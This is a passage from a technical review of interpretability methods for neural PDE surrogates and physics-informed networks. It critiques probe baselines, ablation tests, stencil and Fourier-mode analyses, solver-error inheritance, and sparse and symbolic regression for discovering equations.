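A raw-input baseline fits the probe to the network's input instead of its hidden features. It identifies derivatives that the probe can read just as well from the input. Internò and colleagues used this baseline in their study of surrogates. For the internal energy of the turbulent gas layer, predictions from the best surrogate's features had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values, while a linear regression on the raw fields reached 0.32. For a simulated red supergiant star, the two correlations were 0.91 and 0.25.

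A raw-input baseline should have the same form as the probe it checks, but the baseline for the gas layer does not. Internò and colleagues' probe uses the same weights at every grid point and then sums the results, while their baseline has a separate weight for every grid point. This makes the comparison less fair, because the baseline has to fit far more weights to the same data. The input includes the pressure, and the internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the domain. A baseline built like the probe could therefore give the pressure a weight of 1.5 and every other input a weight of zero, and its only error would be the change in energy over one time step.

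For derivatives, the baseline's inputs also determine what the comparison tests. A linear regression on the input at x − h, x and x + h recovers the finite-difference slope and curvature exactly, because both are weighted sums of those values. No hidden layer of a surrogate can do better, so the researcher needs a nonlinear target such as u u_x. For the wave u = sin x, this term equals ½ sin 2x, which is uncorrelated over a full period with every linear combination of neighbouring values of u. If the baseline receives only u(x), the comparison tests whether the layer contains information from neighbouring points.

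A PINN's raw inputs are only x and t, and a linear fit to them would be a weak baseline, so the table includes a cubic polynomial as a stronger one. For the advection term in the advection–diffusion equation, the polynomial reaches 0.963, so the hidden layer's 0.999 adds very little. The hidden layer adds more for the diffusion terms. In the Gaussian Burgers problem, it scores more than 0.6 above both the polynomial and the null. Its lead over the stronger baseline falls to 0.37 for modified Burgers and 0.30 for advection–diffusion.

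Even these leads depend on the choice of polynomial. Patil and colleagues write that the output alone does not provide the second-derivative terms in this form. In the advection–diffusion problem, however, u falls steadily across the front at any given time, so u and t together determine the position within the front and the exact curvature there. The curvature is roughly a cubic function of u, and its size shrinks as the front widens over time. A cubic polynomial cannot include a u³t term, so a higher-degree one would probably score well above 0.703.

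Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's can also hide something the layer adds. Suppose a derivative is the sum of two unrelated maps with equal variance, and the baseline holds one map while the layer holds the other. Each has an R² of 0.5, so the difference is zero. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by fitting one probe to the baseline and another to the baseline and the layer together. In the example, adding the layer raises R² from 0.5 to 1. In the language model RoBERTa, they found that most of the part-of-speech information lost in later layers was already available from the input layer, whereas simple subtraction had suggested only that the information was lost.

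### Travelling waves and fields that move together

Some solutions make a fair test almost impossible. Patil and colleagues kept two travelling waves out of their main test because, as noted earlier, u can determine u_x in a wave of fixed shape. On a pulse it leaves the sign of the slope open, but their panel includes the absolute slope, which loses that protection. Their KdV pulse satisfies

u_x² = 2u² − 2u³ and u_xx = 2u − 3u²

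so its absolute slope and its curvature are both functions of u. The probe for the absolute slope had an R² of 0.994, slightly below the null's 0.997.

Their other travelling wave was a front in the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a population that spreads and grows:

u_t = 0.01 u_xx + 5u(1 − u)

On this front, the absolute slope is proportional to u(1 − √u), while the growth term is proportional to u(1 − u). Both are humps centred on the front, and they differ only by the factor 1 + √u, which stays between 1 and 2. The best atom had a correlation of 0.98 with each, so these correlations can't show whether it follows the slope or the growth.

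Partial correlation helps when two fields overlap without determining each other. For each atom, Patil and colleagues regress out every other quantity in the panel. In the Schrödinger PINN, several atoms looked alike because they were active along the path of the same moving pulse. The atoms for the pulse's amplitude and for its real and imaginary parts had partial correlations of 0.73 to 0.91. The atom assigned to the slope of the amplitude had only 0.21 to 0.35, so it mostly followed the pulse. In the Burgers PINN, the atom assigned to the absolute slope correlated slightly more with u than with the slope.

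The controls should also include the coordinates. In the failed advection PINN, the atom described earlier seemed to follow x − 30t, but controlling for t showed that it followed time. Over the domain, x has a variance of 1/3 and 30t has a variance of 75, so time accounts for 99.6% of the variance of x − 30t. For the PINN with speed 1, time accounts for only 20% of the variance of x − t. Comparing against null networks did not reveal this error, because the best atom scored 0.94 averaged over training runs, against a null of 0.86, and would have counted as a success.

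### A target that should not beat the null

A negative-control target is a quantity that the trained network should encode no better than the null networks do. If its correlation with the trained network's features still exceeds the null, something is wrong with the analysis. Patil and colleagues used the absolute value of u, reasoning that any network can represent it.

That prediction could hardly fail, because the null networks scored 0.988, 0.998 and 0.996 on the three test equations. R² cannot exceed 1, so no PINN could have beaten them by the required 0.05. The control confirms that easy targets don't produce false positives, but it doesn't test hard targets such as the diffusion terms.

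A harder negative control would be as sharp as the real derivative, but in the wrong places. For the Gaussian Burgers problem, the researcher could reflect the map of v u_xx from left to right, which keeps the same values and equally steep transitions. If a probe on the trained PINN beat the null on this reflected map, then the PINN's units would be better at fitting sharp maps in general. This control wouldn't work for the original Burgers problem, which starts from −sin(πx). Reflecting its diffusion term only flips the sign, so a probe would recover the reflected map just as well as the original.

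### What failed PINNs encode

Patil and colleagues kept the PINNs that had not learned their equations. The Allen–Cahn PINNs had an average error of 93%, and with a linear probe they did not beat the null on any of five quantities. For the absolute slope, their R² was 0.32, compared with 0.53 for the null.

The PINNs for a sharper Burgers shock had an error of 30% and also scored below the null on the absolute slope (0.54 against 0.82). But this null set included the three PINNs trained on the original Burgers problem, which has the same starting profile and about three times the viscosity. Those networks had learned a shock in the same place, and three out of 23 are enough to determine the 95th percentile. The result may show only that the failed PINNs represented the shock less well than networks trained on nearly the same problem.

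The advection PINNs with speed 30 had an error of 98%, yet their probes beat the null on three of four quantities. The scores were between 0.16 and 0.20, and the null scores were no higher than 0.042. The size of a score matters as well as whether it beats the null. A researcher who checked only the null comparison would have counted these networks as encoding the slope of a wave they had failed to learn.

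Patil and colleagues suggest using their method to diagnose what a PINN has learned. Anyone with the reference solution can detect failure without the method by measuring the PINN's error directly. The probes and atoms add some detail about the failure, such as the atom that seemed to follow the wave but actually followed time.

### How far the results reach

All twelve problems have one space dimension, and all 36 PINNs have the same architecture and training procedure. Two of the three equations in the preregistered test are closely related to the Burgers problem used in development, so the test provides more evidence about steep fronts than about equations in general.

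The random split of grid points discussed earlier makes high scores easier to achieve for every network, including the null networks, so it can't easily explain a gap as large as 0.99 versus 0.15. Patil and colleagues do not list the split among their limitations.

Some of the researchers' advance predictions failed. The KdV slope did not beat its null, and a single atom carried almost all of the slope of the Fisher–KPP front, which they had expected to be spread over many atoms. They acknowledge that the people who developed the analysis also wrote the predictions, and that an independent replication would be more convincing. A replication would need little computing time, since all their experiments, including the null networks, took about three and a half hours on one graphics card. They have released the code and the record of their predictions.

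## Testing whether the network computes and uses the derivative

A linear probe can decode a derivative that may play no part in the network's output. The output u of a PINN is a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer, and a linear probe for u_xx on that layer is another weighted sum of the same units. Unless one set of weights is a multiple of the other, the units can change in ways that alter the probe's estimate of u_xx without changing u. The network computes only the sum for u after this layer, so it has no later step that could use u_xx.

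A PINN has little need to encode u_xx in any layer, because the training software computes this derivative for the residual. Under the heat equation, the temperature after a short time step Δt is approximately u + a Δt u_xx, so a field-to-field surrogate that works on arbitrary profiles does have to compute something equivalent to the second term.

Researchers test whether a network computes a derivative by changing the input and measuring how the feature or the output responds. To test whether the network uses a feature, they change the feature itself and measure the effect on the output.

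### Removing a feature

Patil and colleagues removed individual sparse autoencoder atoms from their trained PINNs. Each atom k has a fixed direction d_k in the layer and an activation z_k(x, t), which measures how strongly the atom is present at each point. The layer's values h become

h′(x, t) = h(x, t) − α z_k(x, t) (σ ⊙ d_k)

Here σ is the list of the units' standard deviations, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The formula needs σ because the autoencoder works on standardised units. Setting α to 1 removes the atom completely. The remaining layers then run on h′, and the effect Δu is the original output minus the new one. Because the formula edits the original layer, the autoencoder's reconstruction errors don't affect the result.

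In the last hidden layer, the effect follows directly from the output weights W:

Δu(x, t) = α z_k(x, t) × [W · (σ ⊙ d_k)]

The number in square brackets is the same at every point, so the map of the effect's size is the atom's activation map times a constant. If the atom is active where the field is steep, removing it must change the output there. At this layer, the experiment therefore adds only one thing to the correlation: the constant, which measures how much the output depends on the atom. In layers 3 and 4, the change passes through further nonlinear layers, and the correlation between the effect map and the activation map falls to between 0.76 and 0.91. This is still high, so the activation map largely determines where the effect occurs in those layers too.

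For each physical quantity, Patil and colleagues marked the 20% of points where its absolute value was largest. They removed the atom that best matched the quantity and measured how much of the resulting output change fell at those points. The average share was 48 to 49% in each of layers 3, 4 and 5, compared with the 20% expected if the change were evenly spread. Control atoms, which had correlations below 0.3 with the quantity but changed the output by about the same total amount, gave 21 to 26%. The best-matching atom had a larger share than its controls in all 18 combinations of problem and layer.

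This gap was likely because the controls were chosen for their low correlation and effect maps resemble activation maps. In one Schrödinger example, the shares were 94% for the matching atom and 74% for its control. The control's share was probably this high because most atoms in that PINN are active along the path of the moving pulse.

The effect on the equation's residual is a more demanding test, because it measures whether an atom matters for satisfying the equation. The table gives the factor by which removing a matching atom increased the mean squared residual, divided by the factor for removing its controls. A value of 2 means the factor was twice as large for the matching atom.

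| Problem | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.2 | 0.30 |
| Burgers | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| Allen–Cahn | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Advection, speed 1 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Advection, speed 30 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Schrödinger | 3.4 | 0.86 |
| KdV (both layers together) | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Fisher–KPP (both layers together) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Patil and colleagues predicted that matching atoms would do more damage than controls. The prediction held weakly for KdV, but for Fisher–KPP the controls did about eleven times as much damage as the matching atoms. For the heat equation, which group did more damage depended on the layer.

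One possible reason is that the residual depends on the shape of the output change as well as its size. As in the earlier ripple example, a rough change alters the curvature far more than a smooth change of the same size. The controls matched the size of the change but not its smoothness, so a control with a rougher map could increase the residual more without being more relevant to the equation.

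Patil and colleagues also checked which term of the equation changed most after they removed an atom aligned with one term. The aligned term changed most in only about half the cases, no more often than for the controls. They note that every term depends on u, so any change to u affects them all. A PINN has no internal step at which the diffusion term alone enters the output, so any feature would have difficulty passing this test. The experiments show that these atoms affect the solution and roughly where, but they don't show that the PINN uses u_xx.

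A researcher can make a more precise prediction for a surrogate that adds a·Δt·u_xx to the profile. If a hidden feature carries u_xx, increasing it by 10% should change the next profile by 0.1·a·Δt·u_xx at every point. On a straight temperature ramp, where u_xx is zero, the increase should change nothing. A feature that copies u could pass this test on the cooling bar but would fail it on the ramp.

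### Reading a stencil from the input response

The input of a field-to-field surrogate is a list of grid values, so a researcher can measure how a hidden feature f at position x responds to each of them:

s_j = ∂f(x) / ∂u(x + jh)

Here s_j is the rate at which the feature changes with the input value j grid points to the right. Automatic differentiation gives all the s_j at once, and together they can be read as a stencil.

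The two surrogates for cooling bars described earlier look the same in a correlation test but respond differently to their inputs. Over three neighboring grid values, a feature that copies u has weights 0, 1 and 0, while one that computes the second difference has weights 1/h², −2/h² and 1/h². This difference appears even for the cooling bar because the measurement changes one grid value at a time, which breaks the relation between u and u_xx in the bar's solution.

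For a nonlinear feature, the weights depend on the field. Suppose a unit computes the advection term as u(x) [u(x + h) − u(x − h)] / (2h). Its weights on the left and right neighbours are −u(x)/(2h) and u(x)/(2h), and its weight on the point itself is the estimated slope there. Where u is zero, the unit doesn't respond to its neighbours. Researchers should therefore repeat the measurement at several points and on several fields. If the neighbour weights are proportional to u, the unit computes u u_x rather than u_x.

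A stencil's moments show which derivative it approximates. The moment of order m is

M_m = Σ_j s_j (jh)^m / m!

Replacing each neighbouring value by its Taylor series gives

Σ_j s_j u(x + jh) = M_0 u + M_1 u_x + M_2 u_xx + M_3 u_xxx + …

so each moment is the amount of one derivative in the result. Long and colleagues used moments in 2018 to design PDE-Net, a network whose convolutions are guaranteed to approximate chosen derivatives. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to simulate partially known spatio-temporal dynamics with trainable difference operators*, restate the rule. In one dimension, a stencil approximates the derivative of order p if M_p is 1 and all lower moments are 0. Each further moment that is 0 raises the order of accuracy by one. PDE-Net imposes these conditions during training and leaves the higher moments free. A researcher studying an existing surrogate can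 instead compute the moments from the measured weights and see which conditions hold.

### Central and upwind differences

Two common estimates of the slope show why the higher moments matter. The central difference has a zeroth moment of 0, a first moment of 1 and a second moment of 0. An upwind difference uses only the neighbour on the side the flow comes from. For flow to the right, its weights are −1/h on the left neighbour and 1/h on the point itself. Its zeroth and first moments are also 0 and 1, but its second moment is

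M_2 = (−1/h)(−h)² / 2 = −h/2

The upwind estimate is therefore approximately u_x − (h/2) u_xx. Using it in the advection equation, u_t = −c u_x, adds a diffusion term, (ch/2) u_xx, to the right-hand side.

Correlation barely distinguishes a central difference from an upwind one. For u = sin(kx) and grid spacing h, the central difference is proportional to cos(kx) and the upwind difference to cos(kx − kh/2). Their correlation over a full period is cos(kh/2), which is 0.995 when kh = 0.2, or about 31 grid points per wavelength. A feature that computed either difference would therefore have a correlation of at least 0.995 with both the other difference and the true derivative.

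In a simulation, however, the two differences give very different results. Suppose a wave with kh = 0.2 moves half a grid spacing per time step. A simple upwind solver multiplies its amplitude by 0.995 at each step, so the wave loses 27% of its amplitude by the time it has travelled one wavelength, while the exact solution loses none. The Crank–Nicolson scheme, which uses central differences averaged over the old and new times, preserves the amplitude, and the wave arrives less than 1% of a wavelength late.

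The moments distinguish the two stencils. A change in flow direction also distinguishes them, because an upwind solver then switches to the other neighbour. Huang and colleagues built this behaviour into one of their layers, which mirrors its stencil and reverses its signs when the velocity changes sign. If a Burgers surrogate has learned an upwind difference, its measured weights should change in the same way between regions of positive and negative u.

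### A network whose weights are a stencil

In the simplest surrogate, the stencil can be read directly from the weights. Agyei-Baah, Rahman and Smith (2026), in *An Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Fluid Dynamics*, trained a single convolution with three weights to predict how fluid moves between two parallel walls. The fluid's velocity obeys the heat equation, with viscosity in place of the diffusion constant. Their solver computes each new value as

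u(x) + C [u(x − h) − 2u(x) + u(x + h)]

where C combines the viscosity, time step and grid spacing. After training on the solver's output, they subtracted the part of the network that copies u(x) and divided by C. The remaining weights were 1.00003, −1.99997 and 1.00003, almost exactly the solver's 1, −2 and 1.

A single convolution of this kind, without a constant term or a nonlinearity, can only be a stencil, as Köhler (2026) points out in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether deep networks learn stencils, but it does show which data are enough to determine one. Agyei-Baah and colleagues also trained the network on exact solutions and on a simulation of 619,885 interacting molecules. The last three columns of the table are the rescaled moments, which should be 0, 0 and 1.

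| Training data | Left | Centre | Right | Sum of weights | Right minus left | Diffusion, relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver output | 1.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Exact, smooth start | 0.99 | −1.98 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Exact, jump at the moving wall | 1.10 | −2.20 | 1.09 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.1 |
| Exact, fluid initially at rest | 0.39 | −1.27 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
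| Exact, single decaying wave (run 1) | 0.14 | −0.38 | 0.15 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Exact, single decaying wave (run 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Exact, six different flows | 1.00 | −1.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Molecular simulation | 0.98 | −1.96 | 0.98 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 1.0 |

The single decaying wave has the same form as the cooling bar, with two still walls in place of the cold ends, so u_xx is a constant multiple of u. The data therefore determine only one combination of the three weights. On this grid, the centre weight plus 0.946 times the sum of the other two must be about −0.11. The solver's stencil satisfies this, but so do infinitely many others, and the random starting weights determined which one each training run reached. In run 4 the network copies u almost exactly, shrinking it slightly. If the fluid were moving at the same speed everywhere, with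 no walls to slow it, this network would predict a loss of about 0.5% of that speed at every step. Yet on the training flow, its predicted change correlates perfectly with u_xx.

The lopsided weights for fluid initially at rest have another cause. One wall starts to move abruptly, creating a jump that a three-point stencil can't represent accurately. Training reduced the error by putting more weight on the neighbour nearer the moving wall. When the other wall moved instead, the weights were mirrored. Training on a mixture of flows largely removed such distortions.

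These results suggest repeating a stencil reading on several independently trained surrogates. If a moment changes from run to run, the training data didn't determine it.

The molecular simulation contains no finite differences. The stencil the network learned from it implied a viscosity of about 2.10, compared with an established value of 2.14, so the network had recovered a property of the fluid rather than of a solver. Some random starting weights led to unstable stencils until Agyei-Baah and colleagues adjusted the training procedure.

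### The Fourier-mode test

In a deep surrogate, many layers together determine the response to the input. Patel (2026), in *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, measures that response one wavelength at a time. The test feeds in a small wave, ε cos(2πkx/L), where L is the length of the domain, k is the number of periods that fit in it and ε is 0.01. The surrogate takes one time step, and the ratio of the output's Fourier coefficient to the input's is

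G(k) = (coefficient k of the output) / (coefficient k of the input)

G is a complex number. Its absolute value is the factor by which the step changes the wave's amplitude, and its angle is the shift in the wave's phase. For a linear surrogate with weights s_j,

G = Σ_j s_j e^(ijφ)

where φ = 2πkh/L is the phase difference between neighbouring grid points. G therefore contains the same information as the stencil. A small ε keeps a nonlinear network in the range where it behaves almost linearly. Patel checked this by varying ε from 0.0001 to 0.1, which changed G by at most 1%.

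For the advection equation, the values of G for the exact solution and for a numerical solver are both known formulas. With σ for the number of grid spacings the wave moves per step, they are

exact: G = e^(−iσφ)

upwind: G = 1 − 2σ sin²(φ/2) − iσ sin φ

Crank–Nicolson: G = (1 − ib/2) / (1 + ib/2), with b = σ sin φ

Patel then asks whether the surrogate is closer to the exact solution or to the solver that produced its training data. The attribution coefficient is

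α = Re[(G − G_exact)(G_solver − G_exact)*] / |G_solver − G_exact|²

where the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. (This α is unrelated to the removal strength above.) If the exact and solver values are two points in the plane, α measures how far the surrogate's value has moved along the line from one to the other. It is 0 at the exact value and 1 at the solver's value. A negative α means that the surrogate's error is in the opposite direction to the solver's.

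A single surrogate could give a misleading α. Neural networks tend to learn short waves poorly and damp them, and an upwind solver also damps them. A surrogate trained on upwind data could therefore have a positive α without learning anything specific to that solver.

To separate the two effects, Patel trained identical networks on data from two solvers with different kinds of error. At σ = 0.5, the upwind solver's only error is a loss of amplitude, and the Crank–Nicolson solver's only error is a phase lag. Subtracting one network's G from the other's removes most of any damping the networks share. If damping were the only effect, the difference would be zero. If each network copied its solver perfectly, the difference would equal a value computed from the formulas, which Patel calls the full-imitation ceiling.

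The networks were five-layer convolutional networks, each trained on 4,000 pairs of fields on a 64-point grid. Over wavelengths of at most four grid points, the upwind solver and the surrogate trained on its data both multiplied the amplitude by 0.395 on average in one step. The Crank–Nicolson solver and its surrogate both lagged by 0.824 radians. Both values of α were 1.000, and the difference between the networks exceeded 99.8% of the ceiling in both amplitude and phase.

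The result might have arisen because convolutional networks represent local stencils easily, so Patel repeated the experiment with a Fourier neural operator, which combines values from the whole grid. It reproduced exact solutions almost perfectly when trained on them, with an average amplitude factor of 0.999 and a lag of 0.001 radians. When trained on solver data, it reproduced the solver's errors as closely as the convolutional network had.

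The close match is less surprising given that the training fields contained all wavelengths at similar strength. The networks' mean squared error on solver data was around 10⁻⁷ or lower, and a network could hardly fit such data that well without matching the solver at every wavelength. Realistic simulations often have little energy in short waves, so training on them may constrain a surrogate's response to those waves less tightly.

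Patel's experiments with a forced Burgers equation are closer to that situation. The three solvers differed only in how they computed u u_x, and the experiments compared surrogates with solvers by their energy at short wavelengths after one prediction. Measured by the average difference in log energy, the surrogate trained on upwind data was 5.4 times closer to its own solver than to a more accurate spectral solver, and the one trained on central-difference data was 26.8 times closer. On fields from the spectral solver, a version of α computed from the fields themselves was about 2.8 for both surrogates, meaning that their errors were in the same direction as their solvers' but nearly three times as large. The surrogates therefore imitated their solvers much less exactly on unfamiliar fields.

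The test also has to use single steps. When Patel let the Burgers surrogates run on their own predictions, all of them smoothed the field too much, which hid the differences they had inherited from the solvers.

### Whose derivative the surrogate learned

A surrogate trained on simulations may therefore have learned the solver's version of the derivative. For example, on a grid with h = 0.02, where the fluid moves at speed 1, an upwind difference adds diffusion of about 0.01, ignoring errors from the time step. The viscosity in the Burgers problem is only 0.01/π, or about 0.0032, so a surrogate that copied the upwind solver would simulate a fluid about four times as viscous as the one in the equation.

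*What You See is Not What You Get* (Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller, 2024) describes a similar problem in hybrid models, where a conventional solver handles the known terms of an equation and a neural network supplies a missing one, such as diffusion in their Burgers example. If the hybrid model and the solver that generated its training data use different stencils for advection, the network has to learn the diffusion term plus the difference between the two truncation errors. They conclude that such models are likely to generalise well only when the truncation errors match, which happens when both use the same numerical scheme.

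Testing on more data from the same solver can't reveal inherited errors, as both Patel and Köhler stress. The test data contain the same errors, so a surrogate that copies them scores better than one that has learned the exact equation.

However, a surrogate doesn't always reproduce the errors of the solver it was trained on. Köhler analyses a surrogate for the heat equation that has the form of a simple explicit solver, but its one coefficient is fitted to the output of an implicit solver. The fit uses a wave with about seven grid points per wavelength. For a wave with four, Köhler's formulas give an exact amplitude factor of 0.540 per step, compared with 0.667 for the implicit solver and 0.585 for the surrogate. The surrogate is more accurate than its training data because its form can't reproduce the implicit solver's errors at every wavelength, and the errors it makes instead are smaller.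 Patel's networks were flexible enough to match their solvers at all wavelengths and were trained on fields that contained all of them.

A small amount of exact data can also change which version a surrogate follows. When Patel continued training the convolutional networks on 25 exact samples, α fell from 1.000 to 0.008 for the upwind surrogate and to −0.021 for the Crank–Nicolson one. But even with 4,000 exact samples, the mean squared error against the exact solution fell only to 0.0035, about the same as for a convolutional network trained on exact data from the start. An α near 0 shows that the solver's characteristic error is gone, but the surrogate may still be inaccurate in other ways.

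Researchers who correlate a surrogate's features with finite differences should include the stencil of the solver that generated the training data as a target. Correlation barely distinguishes one stencil from another, so they should compare the fits by the size of the remaining error, or calculate the moments from the feature's response to its input.

### Different computations with the same response

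The Fourier-mode test uses only the surrogate's inputs and outputs, so it can't show how the surrogate computes its prediction or whether any hidden feature holds a derivative. For example, Patel's convolutional network and Fourier neural operator responded almost identically to every wave when trained on the same solver, but they could represent a second derivative differently. The convolutional network combines neighbouring values, so the derivative could appear as a difference between neighbours. The Fourier neural operator transforms the whole field into waves, multiplies each by learned numbers and transforms back, so the derivative could appear as a multiplication of each wave by −(2πk/L)².

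A surrogate may not represent the derivative separately. The three-weight network of Agyei-Baah and colleagues computes the next velocity in one step, as a weighted average of three values with weights of about 0.045, 0.910 and 0.045. The second difference appears only after the researcher subtracts u(x) from this average. No unit in the network equals u_xx, although the network's predictions depend on the curvature in exactly the way the solver's do.

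To test a particular feature, a researcher can feed in the same small waves and record the feature instead of the output. If the unit copies u, the ratio of its response to the input wave is the same at every wavelength. For a central difference the ratio is i sin(φ)/h, and for an upwind difference with flow to the right it is (1 − e^(−iφ))/h, where h is the grid spacing and φ is the wave's phase change from one grid point to the next. If the feature passes this test, changing it should alter the surrogate's output by the amount the equation predicts.

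This is harder when the derivative is spread over many units. A probe's weights show how to read the derivative from the layer, but they don't determine how to change it, because many changes to the units would raise the probe's estimate of u_xx by the same amount. Each could have a different effect on the output. If one of these changes has no effect on the output, the surrogate may still use the derivative in a form that the change didn't alter.

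## From an encoded derivative to a written equation

Suppose a surrogate passes all of these tests, so that one of its features computes u_xx from any input field and changing that feature changes the output as the heat equation predicts. The correlation between the feature and u_xx still doesn't provide what the researcher needs to write down an equation, which is a list of candidate terms, a way to select the few that matter, a coefficient for each, and data on which rival formulas would make different predictions.

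### Selecting terms from a library

Sparse regression starts from a library, a list of candidate terms. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced the best-known version, SINDy, in 2016 for ordinary differential equations, which describe change in time only. In *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations* (2016), Rudy, Brunton and colleagues added spatial derivatives to the library and called the method PDE-FIND.

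Raissi (2018), in *Deep Hidden Physics Models*, writes out a typical library for Burgers' equation with a viscosity of 0.1. It contains 1, u, u² and u³, each multiplied by 1, u_x, u_xx or u_xxx, which makes 16 terms. The method assumes that u_t is a weighted sum of them:

u_t = c_1 + c_2 u + c_3 u² + … + c_16 u³ u_xxx

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate u_t and all 16 terms at many points in space and time.
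2. Find the coefficients by least squares, or by ridge regression if some terms nearly duplicate others.
3. Set every coefficient smaller than a chosen threshold to zero, and refit the remaining terms.
4. Repeat step 3 until no more coefficients fall below the threshold.

With good data, only u u_x and u_xx remain, with coefficients near −1 and 0.1. Trying every subset of the library instead would take 65,536 regressions, and each additional term would double that number. Without the threshold, nearly every term would get a non-zero coefficient, because each can fit a little of the noise. *Robust Data-Driven Discovery of Partial Differential Equations under Uncertainties* (2021) describes assuming that the equation is sparse as a guard against such overfitting.

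The threshold itself needs care. A threshold of 0.2 would wrongly remove the diffusion term, whose coefficient is 0.1.

Besides the noise in estimated derivatives, Raissi points out two weaknesses of sparse regression. The library may not contain the right term, and making it large enough becomes impractical when there are many variables. The method also finds only coefficients that multiply whole terms, so it cannot find α in sin(αu), even with sines in the library.

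### Searching over formulas

In symbolic regression, the researcher supplies variables and operations, such as addition, multiplication and sine, and a program combines them into formulas. The researcher doesn't need to list finished terms. PySR, which most of the studies below use, stores each formula as a tree. For example, the product u u_x has three nodes: the multiplication, u and u_x.

PySR begins with several populations of formulas. It repeatedly draws a few at random, copies one of the best of them, and changes the copy by altering, adding or removing a node, or by exchanging parts with another formula. It also adjusts the constants. It records the most accurate formula found so far for each number of nodes.

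Longer formulas usually fit better, so the program needs a rule for when to stop adding nodes. PySR gives each formula on its record the score

ln(error of the next simpler formula / error of this formula) / (number of added nodes)

and picks the highest. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, show such a record from a search for a force law. Going from 16 to 18 nodes cut the error from 0.0260 to 0.0128, a score of 0.35. Going from 18 to 20 nodes cut it only to 0.0125, a score of 0.01. The formula with 18 nodes had the highest score, and it had the correct form.

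The number of possible formulas is enormous. The longest formula in AI Feynman, a benchmark of physics equations, has 40 nodes when written as a tree. In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) calculate that even if the tree's shape were known, there would be about 1.4 × 10³² ways to fill in the operations and variables.

Their program first fits a neural network to the data and uses its derivatives to split the problem into smaller ones. For example, if f(x, y) is a function of x plus a function of y, the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is zero everywhere, and the program can search for the two parts separately. This check becomes unreliable when second derivatives are off by about 10%, so Ibata and colleagues needed networks with much more accurate derivatives than usual. With these networks, the program recovered all 120 equations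 in the benchmark from noise-free data, which no program had done before.

### When a perfect fit leaves the equation open

Even a perfect search can't find the right equation if the data fit several equations equally well. For example, a single decaying sine wave on a bar of length 1 satisfies u_t = a u_xx, u_t = −aπ² u, and every weighted average of the two. A finer grid doesn't help, because both equations hold exactly for this field. Preferring the equation with fewer terms doesn't help choose between these two either, since each has one term on the right-hand side.

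Sparse regression would still return an answer. Let c_1 be the coefficient of u_xx and c_2 the coefficient of u. With a = 0.01, the fit is perfect whenever

−9.87 c_1 + c_2 = −0.0987

Ridge regression with a tiny penalty gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, c_1 = 0.0099 and c_2 = −0.0010. A threshold between their magnitudes removes the u term, and refitting leaves u_t = 0.01 u_xx, the heat equation.

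This success depends on the unit of length. If the researcher measures the same bar in units one tenth as long, its length becomes 10 and a becomes 1. Ridge regression then gives c_1 = 0.0096 and c_2 = −0.098. Thresholding removes u_xx, and the result is u_t = −0.0987 u, an equation without diffusion. Standardising the two terms first would remove this dependence, but the regression would then split the effect equally between them.

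Starting the bar with sin(πx) + sin(2πx), again with a = 0.01, distinguishes the two equations. The heat equation predicts that after one unit of time the first wave keeps 91% of its amplitude and the second keeps 67%, while the rival equation predicts 91% for both. Single waves on two bars of different lengths would also work, because the longer bar cools more slowly under the heat equation.

The KdV equation, u_t = −u u_x − u_xxx, presents a harder case. Its travelling pulses, called solitons, have the form

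u = 3c sech²(√c (x − ct)/2)

Any shape that moves at constant speed c also satisfies u_t = −c u_x. On data from one soliton, this advection equation fits as well as the KdV equation and has one term instead of two, so a preference for fewer terms leads to the wrong equation.

A second soliton of a different height distinguishes the KdV equation from an advection equation, even if the two pulses never collide. A pulse of height 3 moves at speed 1, and a pulse of height 12 moves at speed 4. The KdV equation predicts both speeds correctly, but an advection equation fitted to the small pulse predicts speed 1 for both.

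Raissi found a similar dependence on the data with a method that uses no library. One network represents the field, and a second takes in u, u_x and u_xx and returns u_t. After training on a Burgers solution that started from a sine wave, the learned equation reproduced that solution with an error of 0.5%. It also predicted an unseen solution that started from a Gaussian hump, with an error of 7.3%. When Raissi trained on the hump and tested on the sine wave, the method failed.

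Raissi's explanation is that the sine wave produces richer dynamics. One likely reason is that the hump's velocity has the same sign everywhere, so a network trained on it never receives half of the velocities in the sine-wave solution.

The error rose when Raissi gave the second network extra inputs. On the hump, it went from 7.3% to 26% with time added, 42% with position added, and 146% with both. The network could then fit some of the changes in the training data based on where and when they happened, and these relations did not carry over to a new solution.

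### Where SPIKE's coefficients come from

Miñoza reports recovering the coefficients of several equations with SPIKE to within 1%. The main text connects this to the hidden features, describing their high correlations with derivatives as "enabling post-hoc coefficient recovery". The paper's appendix makes clear, however, that the coefficients come from the separate regression mentioned earlier, which uses derivatives of the PINN's output and not the hidden features. For Burgers' equation, the least-squares fit is

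u_t = c_1 u u_x + c_2 u_xx

The results were −0.9999 and 0.0100, compared with true values of −1 and 0.01. The largest error for any equation was 0.52%.

Miñoza supplied the correct terms in advance, so the regression had none to select. The coefficients were not new information either. Training a PINN on this equation minimises the average of

(u_t + u u_x − 0.01 u_xx)²

and the regression then looks for the c_1 and c_2 that minimise the average of

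(u_t − c_1 u u_x − c_2 u_xx)²

Training has already made this average very small at c_1 = −1 and c_2 = 0.01. Recovering those values confirms that training succeeded, but it doesn't show that the network discovered them. The published list of coefficients leaves out the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky and Schrödinger equations, for which the residuals stayed large.

The side branch could still help indirectly. Miñoza argues that it makes the PINN more accurate and its derivatives cleaner. But the published coefficients all come from one version with the branch, with none from a plain PINN for comparison.

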